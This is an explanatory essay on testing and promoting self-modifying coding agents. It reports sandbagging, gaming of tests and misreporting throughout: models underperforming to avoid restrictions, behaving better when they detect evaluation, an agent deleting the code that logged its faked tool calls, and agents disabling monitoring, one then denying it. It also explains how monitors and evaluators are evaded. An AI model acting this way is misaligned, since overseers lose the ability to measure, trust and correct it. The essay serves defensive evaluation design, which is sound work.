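An agent can sandbag without being hostile. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) presents a theoretical model of safety testing in which sandbagging is a rational agent's best policy. As a toy example, suppose an agent earns one point for each ticket it resolves. The company will halt it if it resolves more than 60 of 100 test tickets, and otherwise will let it handle 1,000 more. An agent that resolves all 100 earns 100 points, while one that resolves 60 can earn 1,060. Training that rewards the long-run total would favour the lower test score.

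Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, told OpenAI's o3 model that it was taking a test that could block its deployment. In one version, a score above a certain level would block deployment, and in the other, a score below that level would. Over the course of training meant to improve its capabilities, the model's reasoning about being evaluated rose significantly only in the first version. The comparison covers what the model wrote in its reasoning, so it is weaker evidence about the model's scores. But it suggests that a company can't measure a model's awareness of tests once and assume the result applies to every gate.

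### Evidence of sandbagging since 2024

The best-known early experiment comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues gave models multiplication problems, along with documents from which the models learned that developers would remove their arithmetic skill if they scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of the problems correctly when it had a reason to do well and 34% when it had a reason to do badly. Two other models showed smaller drops. Nobody had told the models to underperform, although the experiment made the incentive obvious. These models are now far out of date.

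Later models also sandbagged. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes did so to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give results for o3 on a question-answering test where a high score had bad consequences and the model had no assigned goal. It sandbagged in 1.7% of runs at the end of its capability training and in 10.8% after the further training that preceded its release. Reasoning about grading and oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs over the same period. The further training included alignment training, which evidently didn't remove the behaviour.

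In a different test, on falsifying logs, misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7% of runs after the same further training, and reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

The evidence from 2026 is more about whether models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, than whether they are inclined to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the company instructed Astra to sandbag, the model could evade monitors built to detect this. To judge whether a model failed on purpose, OpenAI relies heavily on reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, but Astra's has become less informative.

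One alternative is to look for signs of sandbagging in the answers themselves. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) adapts medical tests that catch patients who feign memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing will average 25 correct answers and will score 15 or lower only about 1% of the time. A score that low suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. However, small language models told to underperform didn't show this pattern. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), examines a different irregularity in the answers but concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated model might not show it. The medical method also can't detect a deliberate drop from 90% to 60%, which is the more worrying case at a gate.

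Testers with access to a model's weights can add a little random noise to them. Noise normally makes a model worse, but Tice and colleagues found in 2024 that it can improve the scores of a model that is sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) put detection methods to a harder test. A red team prepared five models, some trained to underperform under certain conditions and others designed as decoys. A blue team then tried to work out which ones were sandbagging, and on which tasks, but couldn't do so reliably.

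A low score at a restrictive threshold is weak evidence that an agent is harmless, and the company should keep the spending caps whatever the score.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers measure it by asking the model directly or by looking for signs of it in the model's reasoning or internal activity, and the two approaches give very different estimates.

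*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. It scored each model by AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. The paper also shows that such scores are fragile. Using the same questions for every model can lower a score by up to 0.08, and differences in which model wrote the real transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like they seemed. The paper treats the result as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming that the model answers honestly.

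Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found a much larger difference with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. A separate copy of the model classified 98.9% to 100% of runs from six groups of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The model raised the possibility of a test much less often when it wasn't asked. Its reasoning showed awareness of an alignment test in 26.8% of runs on scheming tests and 0.018% of real conversations.

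Recent system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, show the unprompted rates rising.

| Model | Where testers looked | Runs with signs of awareness | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning in Apollo's tests | 41.1% | GPT-5.5: 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning in replays of OpenAI's own coding work | 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal activity during Anthropic's behavioural audits | 43% | Three earlier models: 32% to 36% |

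The first two rows come from OpenAI. Astra's rate in Apollo's tests reached 50.6% at the highest reasoning effort. In one of those tests, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour provided little evidence about the model's alignment either way, given its awareness and the three days available for testing.

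The Mythos figure is narrower, counting only transcripts in which evaluation awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. The 43% are transcripts that scored 6 or higher. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how those choices changed, or in which direction. For an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that awareness had risen significantly but had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

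A company deciding whether to promote an agent needs that missing estimate because, in the worst case, the agent could fail far more often on real tasks than in testing. Suppose an agent is careful only when it believes it is being tested, and fails once in 10,000 tasks when careful and once in 100 when careless. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, it will fail about 2 in 10,000 test tasks and 95 in 10,000 real ones. Running thousands more test tasks would give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in testing, but not of the rate on real tasks.

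### What happens when awareness changes

Researchers can check how close a real model is to that worst case by changing how aware it is of being tested and observing its behavior. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity associated with suspicion of fake or fictional content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Hobbhahn also reports that covert misconduct fell when researchers increased awareness of being tested. At least some of the good behavior in the original tests therefore depended on the model noticing that it was being tested.

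*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a simpler experiment that left the models' internals alone. peralice added one line to a task on which models tend to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and used a single task. But a change that large between two successive versions means that if one model behaves much the same when told it is being tested, a company can't assume the next one will too.

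Other evidence points the opposite way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect. Its success rate rose when the stated purpose was correct and fell when it was false. The models that most often guessed the wrong purpose had the largest gaps between tests and real work.

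A model may also misbehave because it thinks nothing in the test is real. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, where it attacked targets outside its assignment. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation. If it attacks such targets only when it correctly believes it is in one, the result is much weaker evidence of danger. However, OpenAI notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking forbidden actions in real incidents.

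There is no standard correction for evaluation awareness, because a test can make an agent look either safer or more dangerous than it is. The company has to find out which for each kind of test.

### Building a test for an agent that expects one

An obvious precaution is to publish the rule but hide which tasks test it. The coding agent may know that it will fail if it skips a required approval, as long as it can't tell which tickets check for this. Hsu and Arnesen's results support this, since a model's guess about the purpose of a particular task affected its behaviour much more than merely knowing that it was in a test.

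Hidden tasks eventually become known, so the company should also draw new ones for each decision. OpenAI built some of Astra's alignment tests after training finished. In one of them, a model runs into a warning or an access restriction during office work. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Training couldn't have selected for doing well on a test that didn't yet exist, although Astra may still have recognised it as a test.

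Collecting enough new tasks for a promotion takes a long time. If 200 suitable tickets arrive each day, the company will need five months to collect 30,000. It could save new tasks for tests that need only a few hundred, such as tests of whether the agent respects its limits, and include a sample of new tickets in the large test. If the agent resolves 96% of the old tickets and 90% of equally difficult new ones, the company should base its decision on the 90%.

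Records of real work help with the remaining problem, that tests look like tests. Williams and colleagues developed a way of using them:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model.
2. Cut each one off just after a message from the user.
3. Let the new model write the next reply.
4. Count the misbehaviour in the replies and treat the rate as a forecast.
5. After release, check the forecast against what the model does in real use.

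With GPT-5.2, the detector classified only 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. The method also predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of some kind of prohibited content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

The forecasts aren't precise enough to replace the company's other tests. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, and the forecasts as a whole were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Sampling would also usually miss rare disasters, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

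Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent's tools have to respond. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to outside services. When a judge had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When OpenAI later replayed coding tasks with Astra, the figure was 42.6%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of those replays, compared with 0.76% of the original runs. Several models had produced the original runs, so differences between models may explain part of that gap. Still, a simulation that is realistic enough for one model may not be realistic enough for a later one.

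Varying the threshold in secret achieves less than fixing it at the low end of the range, which is also simpler and more cautious. Suppose the company will halt the agent at a time horizon somewhere between 20 and 30 hours and draws the exact number in secret. An agent that knows the range and wants to be sure of avoiding the halt will aim below 20, as it would if the threshold were fixed at 20. An honest agent with a horizon of 25 hours would go without the added safeguards half the time.

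It seems more useful to vary the consequences, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya did. The company could randomly assign each batch of tasks to count towards either the agent's promotion or a halt, and tell the agent which. It wouldn't have to lie, as long as it used the scores as announced. If the agent resolves 90% of tickets in the first group and 85% in the second, the company would need about 680 tickets in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A gap would be strong evidence of deliberate adjustment, but finding no gap would be weaker evidence against it, because an agent that understood the purpose of the comparison could behave the same way in both groups.

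### How much of the rule to publish

Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes that AI companies remove details of particular tests, training environments and oversight methods from the text on which they train potentially dangerous models. A model that knows less about how its developers grade it would gain less from reasoning about the grading. Cam admits that the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments, with experiments still under way. The protection would be incomplete for an agent that can search the web or read its company's internal documents.

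One reason to disclose the criteria is that an agent can hardly respect a limit nobody has told it about. In the UK institute's exercises, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Developers also need to know the criteria. If they have to guess, they will probably optimise for whatever they remember of the last test, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

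People outside the company need the rule for a different reason. They can't judge a claim such as "safer than its predecessor" without knowing what the company's tests measure and what score counts as passing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that such a claim means the model scored better on tests somebody built, and that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game. If the coding agent wipes a customer's records, a court may want to know which standard it had passed and whether the company set that standard before or after seeing the results, since a secret rule is easy to change without anyone outside noticing.

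Tests that a model can recognise can also lead a company to publish fewer results. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of three families of extreme scenarios because the model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour to be representative. Withholding them was defensible, and better than publishing a reassuring number, but it left readers without a result on blackmail and attempted murder.

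Most of this conflict goes away if the company separates the rule from the material. Drug regulators do something similar when they expect a trial's main rules in advance but let the sponsor keep some details confidential. For the coding agent, the division might be:

| Information | When to publish it |
|---|---|
| What the test measures, the scoring rule, the threshold and the permitted error | Before the test |
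| Test tasks and their answers | After the company has retired them |
| Which live tickets the company will check, and when | After the decision |
| Scores, including how often the agent showed awareness of a test | With the decision |

To show that it hasn't swapped the hidden tasks, the company can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file containing them before the test. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. It reveals nothing useful about the tasks, but once the company releases the file, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the tasks are the same.

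Restrictive thresholds are the hardest to publish, because a sandbagging agent that knows the exact number knows how low to score. Hiding the number would also hide it from the people the safeguards protect, and an agent could still avoid the restrictions by scoring very low. On balance, the company should publish the number and focus on checking whether low scores are genuine.

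## When the agent can influence the test

An agent can tailor its behaviour to the criteria if it knows them. It can also raise its score without doing the task better if it has access to the test or to the data and records behind it. A coding agent is unusually well placed to do this because its job is to edit code, and tests, logs and scoring scripts are all code.

### Channels of influence

| Channel | How it might happen with the coding agent | Main defence |
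|---|---|---|
| Writing the tests | It tests its own bug fix only on the case it fixed | Judge the fix with tests it didn't write |
| Supplying the data | It hands hard tickets to staff, and the company builds the test from tickets it finished | Sample from all the tickets that arrived |
| Choosing what to submit, and how often | It submits forty variants of an edit until one passes | Count every attempt, or make attempts costly |
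| Altering scoring code or records | It changes a log format, and the failure counter stops finding failures | Keep scoring, logging and records out of its reach |
| Swaying the judge | It writes longer, more confident reports, and an AI or human reviewer marks them up | Check the judge against a slower, more reliable procedure |
| Changing later conditions | Customers learn what it handles well and send more of that | Run a fixed reference version on the same tickets |

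An agent can influence the test without planning to. Suppose 1,000 tickets arrive and the agent hands the 100 hardest to staff, as its instructions may tell it to. It resolves 95% of the rest but would resolve only 30% of the hard ones. A test built from the tickets it kept would show a 95% success rate, but its rate over all 1,000 would be 88.5%.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) separates two problems that need different remedies. In ordinary reward hacking, the agent earns a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and the remedy is a better measure. In wireheading, the agent controls the signal that reports its score. A better measure doesn't help because the agent can overwrite its result too. The developer has to build the system so that the agent can't reach the signal.

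### When the agent changes what it is measured on

A navigation app that recommends an empty road soon fills it with cars. Researchers call it performative prediction when acting on a prediction changes the predicted outcome.

Suppose the coding agent resolves 98% of small bugs and 80% of large ones. In its first month, customers send equal numbers of each, and it resolves 89% overall. Customers notice the difference and start taking their large bugs elsewhere. By the sixth month, four in five of the bugs they send are small, and the agent resolves 94.4% overall. It would now pass a gate set at 92%, although it hasn't changed.

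If the company keeps adjusting the agent to the new tickets, the tickets keep responding. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* cites a result by Perdomo and colleagues from 2020 on when such a loop settles down. Let ε be how far the data move for each unit of change in the system, β how strongly the adjustment reacts to changed data, and γ how sharply the system's loss rises away from its best setting. Repeated adjustment is sure to converge if

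ε < γ / β

For example, suppose the company tunes the agent to the average ticket length, and customers write 100 words plus half the length the agent is tuned for. If β and γ are equal, as they are for squared error, the condition is ε < 1, and here ε is 0.5. An agent tuned for 100 words gets tickets of 150 words. Each time the company retunes it, the length rises, to 175, then 187.5, and approaches 200. If customers instead added 1.2 words for each word the agent is tuned for, the tickets would grow without limit.

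A loop can settle while customers are still badly served, for example because they have stopped sending large bugs. The company can detect part of the problem by running a frozen reference version of the agent on a random share of the same tickets. In the example, the frozen version would also score 94.4%, so the company would see that the agent hadn't improved. It would also have to track the mix of tickets to see that customers had stopped sending large bugs.

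### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-editing coding agent whose score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%, also supplied a clear case of an agent defeating a check. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a loop that starts from one simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. A high score raises a version's chance of selection, and having many working descendants lowers it.
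2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks, to show that it can still edit code, and then 50 more. On SWE-bench, the strongest versions attempt another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored below its parent.

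The last step is far looser than any of the statistical gates, and this helped. The ancestors of the best final agent include two versions that scored worse than their parents. A gate that required an improvement every time would have rejected those versions and ended that lineage. A company can get the benefits of both approaches by keeping weak versions in a sandboxed archive and applying its modification gate only to the version it deploys.

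The gains seem to have been real. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, although it had not been selected for that benchmark. It also outperformed the starting agent when the researchers swapped in a different underlying model.

In a side experiment, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its results instead of running the tool. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own summary, describes a faked log of passing unit tests that had never been run. The agent later read the log and treated its changes as tested.

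Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop itself from faking tool calls. Their harness inserted markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points. The researchers told the agent not to change the markers and hid the checking functions from it. Over 150 rounds, one version made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, by removing the code that logged the markers. The checker then found no faked calls because there were no markers to detect, though the model could still fake them.

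A larger test would not have helped, because this version would have scored 2.0 on 30,000 tasks as easily as it did on three. A gate that picked the higher score would also have chosen the cheat over the honest version. The agent could not see the checker, but it could edit the code that produced the checker's evidence. Hiding the checker still helped somewhat, because the agent cheated more often when the checker was visible. The researchers caught this case because the archive recorded every change.

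OpenAI reported something similar in October 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team during a repair, and another removed a monitoring component while moving a program to a new setup. Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. The second told its user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. The motive matters less for a gate than the access, because both agents could weaken the monitoring during an ordinary task, and a version that does so will have fewer recorded problems than one that leaves it running.

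### How cheating spreads

When agents can see each other's work, cheating that succeeds can spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Vaid told the agents not to work around the tests, and to stop and report any problem they couldn't solve. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions, 94% of those who saw a cheating submission accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

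Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate worked well if they came early. When agents saw one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The rates depend heavily on the model and the task. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. In an experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one problem and didn't occur on a second.

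Even so, the study implies that a false acceptance can do more damage when agents share a memory. If the gate wrongly accepts a shortcut from one of ten copies of the coding agent, the other nine may adopt it the same afternoon. Their failures will then share a cause, which breaks the assumption of independent tasks behind most failure bounds. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Keeping rejected cheats out of the shared memory also seems sensible, although nobody has yet tested whether that stops them from spreading.

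### Putting the evaluator out of reach

The main defence is a protected evaluator: tests, scoring code and records that the agent cannot alter. In the Statistical Gödel Machine, the procedure that limits false acceptances over a whole run, Wu and colleagues put four things behind this boundary:

- the evaluator that scores the candidate
- access to the data for the final test
- the code that computes the statistical certificate
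- the permanent record of how much error budget remains

The agent may rewrite anything outside the boundary, which Wu and colleagues say can be built with ordinary database and file-checking methods. Their guarantee assumes that everything inside the boundary works as declared, so it doesn't cover a bug in the scoring code or a leak of the test data.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers suggest a fifth item, the instruments that record what the agent did. If the agent's own code writes the log, the evaluator is only as trustworthy as that code. The company should record commands outside the harness, where the operating system or payment system receives them. It can then check the boundary by giving a few engineers the agent's exact permissions and asking them to get a passing result for a version of the agent that should fail.

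Withholding the test materials until the agent has finished can prevent some cheating with less effort. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* does this with the reference answers and grading tests, so the agent cannot read or edit them. A script then scans the records for suspicious behaviour, other agents check whatever it flags, and a confirmed cheat scores zero. The paper reports no confirmed cases.

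Hidden tests alone are worse at catching cheating than one might expect. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, AI judges and a check for edited test files on programming problems that were easy to cheat on. The AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. A company that can add only one check might do better to have an AI judge read the code.

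Good programmers write tests, so the company can't simply forbid the agent to write them. Sengupta's SEA, the system in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, separates the tests that guide the agent from those used to score it. The agent reads a bug report and writes tests that should reproduce the bug. SEA accepts a test only if it fails on the unrepaired code, since a test that already passes can't be detecting the bug. The accepted tests guide the search for a repair. A separate grader, which the agent never sees, scores the result at the end and doesn't influence the search. If the agent's tests are poor, it wastes effort on bad repairs, but they don't raise its final score.

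The separation assumes that the grader's results don't influence the agent. If the company adjusts the agent after reading the final scores, that assumption no longer holds. The experiments also provide little evidence about SEA's gate for self-modifications, because Sengupta left it out of the live benchmark runs to save time. In single runs on 52 tasks, one model solved four more tasks with the remaining mechanisms and another solved five more, but these gains may be partly due to luck.

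In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an agent notices its own failures and writes itself new rules of behaviour. An outside program replays up to three earlier failures and two earlier successes with the new rule in force. It keeps the rule if at least one failure improves and no measure falls by 0.05 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper states more openly than most its assumption that the agent's tools cannot reach the evaluator, the gate, the replay cases or the record of approvals.

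However, the design assumes that the agent is not adversarial. Tayebati and colleagues don't defend against an agent that manipulates the evaluator, stores its behaviour somewhere else, or writes a rule whose harm none of the measures would show. The gate also has a small weakness. Where no direct measure of success exists, it evaluates a rule using a measure that the agent chose when it wrote the rule.

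The gate is still useful despite the assumption. Of the 383 rules it rejected after a replay, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged something that used to work. Nothing suggests the agents meant to do this, and a gate that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211. A company could reasonably start with a gate like this in a sandbox. For an agent on live systems, the company should ask what would happen if the assumption were false.

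### Correcting a judge that can be swayed

Many tasks have no automatic test. For example, a person or an AI judge must decide whether the coding agent explained a repair clearly, and an edit can help the agent get better ratings from the judge without making it more helpful. Evidence-Governed Evolution, Lonkar's procedure for approving self-modifications, corrects for this by comparing the everyday judge's ratings with those from a slower reference procedure, such as a panel of people using a fixed rubric.

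Suppose an AI judge scores a candidate 12 points above the incumbent. The company draws a fresh sample of 400 tickets and has both the judge and the panel score both versions. On these tickets the judge's estimate of the gain is 7 points higher than the panel's. The corrected gain is

12 − 7 = 5 points

The company must then allow for chance errors in both numbers. If the disagreement between judge and panel has a standard deviation of 30 points from one ticket to the next, the correction from 400 tickets has a standard error of 1.5 points. Lonkar's bound assumes nothing about that spread and is much more demanding. With the same 400 tickets, it would leave a margin of 27 points at a 2.5% error allowance.

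Lonkar wants a new calibration sample for every candidate, because an edit can change the agent's style and with it the judge's bias. A correction measured on a terse version of the agent doesn't apply to a later, chatty one. Reusing a correction would take less work, but somebody would have to show that the judge's bias stays within limits for every version the agent might produce.

These measurements all compare the candidate with the panel, so if the panel is wrong, the corrected score is wrong too. People also prefer confident writing, which can bias the panel's judgments. Hiding which version wrote which answer removes one source of bias, and reporting how often panel members disagree gives some idea of how far to trust them. Lonkar's simulation didn't cover an agent that learns to please the panel as well.

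### Who approves a change to the evaluator?

Evaluators need repairs like any other software, and the agent may be best able to make them. But a certificate from the old evaluator shows only that a candidate scores well under the old rules. Wu and colleagues therefore say that the certificate can't authorise a change to the evaluator, and that such a change needs a separate argument.

In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) let a model edit its own evaluator, but a second evaluator that the model can't edit makes the final judgment. They assume this second evaluator is always right. The system compares the two evaluators at intervals. When the two evaluators disagree, the system accepts an edit to the first only if the edit resolves more of the recorded disagreements without breaking cases that already worked.

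In one experiment, the model had to pack circles into a square. The editable evaluator did not check whether the circles overlapped or extended outside the square. The model exploited this at once and scored 35.5, while the second evaluator gave it zero. After a repair, the editable evaluator still accepted tiny overlaps, and the model exploited those. A second repair fixed this, and the model reached a legitimate score of 2.636, equal to the best known result.

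So the evaluator improved, but each repair came after an exploit. That is harmless in the circle task, where a perfect second evaluator can check results within minutes. The coding agent has no such evaluator, and the closest substitute is a customer discovering that some records are missing.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that two self-modifying systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, kept its procedure for choosing parents fixed. Letting an agent change how it searches for improvements seems acceptable if final approval stays outside its control. If it can also change the approval process, nothing prevents a bad edit from getting the next one approved. Adding a second evaluator to check the first raises the same problem, so the chain has to end with something that the agent can't edit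 and that a person is responsible for.

The coding company could let the agent propose changes to the evaluator but require approval from somebody outside the product team, perhaps an outside auditor. Before approving a change, that person can run the new evaluator on old versions of the agent known to be bad, including some that engineers broke on purpose. If it catches all of 60 such versions, its miss rate for versions of that kind is probably below 5%, by the same 3/n rule that applies to clean tasks. The company should also use the old evaluator to judge any edit that arrives with the new one, so that the edit isn't judged by a test the agent wrote alongside it.

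### Making useless submissions unprofitable

A protected evaluator doesn't stop an agent, or its developer, from submitting weak candidates and hoping one passes by luck. Drug regulators face the same problem, because a company often knows more than the regulator about whether its drug works. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* calls a testing scheme incentive compatible if it discourages applicants who know their product is useless.

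Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, work through an example. A trial costs $10 million, approval earns $1 billion, and the regulator approves 5% of useless drugs by mistake. A company that knows its drug is useless can expect

0.05 × $1,000 million − $10 million = $40 million

from testing it anyway. In general, if a trial costs C, approval earns B and the error rate is α, testing a useless drug loses money when

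α < C / B

Here C/B is 1%, so only an error rate below 1% deters the company.

| Approval earns | Error rate | Average result of testing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | Loses $5 million |
| $1 billion | 5% | Gains $40 million |
| $1 billion | 1% | Breaks even |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | Loses $5 million |

The same 5% test is therefore safe for a minor drug but exploitable for a blockbuster. If there were 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and their makers ran trials on all of them, 5% of the useless drugs and 80% of the effective ones would pass. In that case, 56% of approved drugs would be useless.

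Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, derived the same ratio and estimated it at about 15% for an average phase 3 drug trial. The usual standards are stricter, so they already deter most bluffing, except for drugs with unusually large markets or cheap trials. A stricter test also rejects more good drugs. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, model how a regulator should balance approving bad drugs against rejecting good ones when companies respond to its threshold, and check the model against public data on drug approvals.

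Bates and colleagues also propose replacing the yes-or-no decision with a limit on profit that rises with the evidence. A company that pays C for its trial may earn at most C times the trial's e-value. The e-value of a useless drug averages at most 1, so its maker can't expect to earn back more than it paid. To earn $1 billion from a $10 million trial, the company would need an e-value of 100. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) studies the same kind of contract for adaptive experiments.

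### What an agent could pay with

For a developer, the cost can be money. Checking the coding agent's 30,000 test runs by hand takes about 5,000 hours, which costs $300,000 at $60 an hour. If removing the reviewers would save the product team $2 million, C/B is 15%, and an ordinary 5% test is enough to deter the team from submitting an agent it knows is unfit. But if an automatic checker cuts the cost of the test to $3,000, C/B falls to 0.15%, which is too low for the same 5% test to deter the team.

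*A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, by Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, concludes that a regulator should correct for the number of tests to the extent that extra tests cost the applicant nothing. If costs rise in proportion to the number of tests, no correction is needed. A coding agent that can submit twenty self-modifications a day for pennies is close to the case where extra tests cost nothing, which is an argument for an error budget that covers the whole run.

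It's less clear what the agent itself could stand to lose. An agent doesn't own money, and nobody can assume that it minds losing something. Computing time is the most promising candidate. The company could deduct the time each formal test takes from the agent's computing budget and return at most that amount times the e-value. An edit that takes 10 hours to test and reaches an e-value of 20 would return up to 200 hours. Useless edits would on average return no more time than their tests took, so an agent that submitted nothing else couldn't expect its budget to grow, whether or not it cared about losing time. The protected evaluator would have to keep the ledger, and the promotion gate would still have to cap the total budget, since more computing time is itself a promotion.

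Charges discourage small but real improvements, and they give an agent trained to save its budget a reason to test in private and submit only the lucky results. The company then has to make sure nobody can run the final test without leaving a record.

The other way to raise C/B is to make a wrongful promotion worth less. With the $3,000 test, a team that keeps its savings for a year gains $2 million. If monitoring exposes an unfit agent and returns it to human review within a month, the gain falls to about $167,000, and the highest error rate that still deters bluffing rises from 0.15% to 1.8%.

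## Whether good conduct at one stage predicts the next

Even if nobody has tampered with the test, a promotion gate judges an agent by what it did with fewer permissions than it is about to get. The case for letting agents earn autonomy through good conduct rests on four premises:

1. The company has observed how the agent behaves.
2. The behaviour comes from stable dispositions, or lasting tendencies to act in certain ways.
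3. The dispositions persist when the agent's permissions grow.
4. The dispositions persist when the agent modifies itself.

If all four are true, a coding agent that works honestly under review will also work honestly without it. Employers reason similarly when they give someone more responsibility after a good first year.

### Conduct and the reasons behind it

The company may not have seen the agent's normal behaviour at all, because agents can recognise tests and interfere with records. More of their thinking also now leaves no written trace. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Even without seeing the agent's reasoning, a company that logs commands outside the harness and reviews real tickets will observe most actions whose effects appear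 quickly, but it will know much less about harm that takes months to surface.

Two agents can behave the same way for different reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that earned rewards for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. Its scores did not reveal this as long as the coin stayed there.

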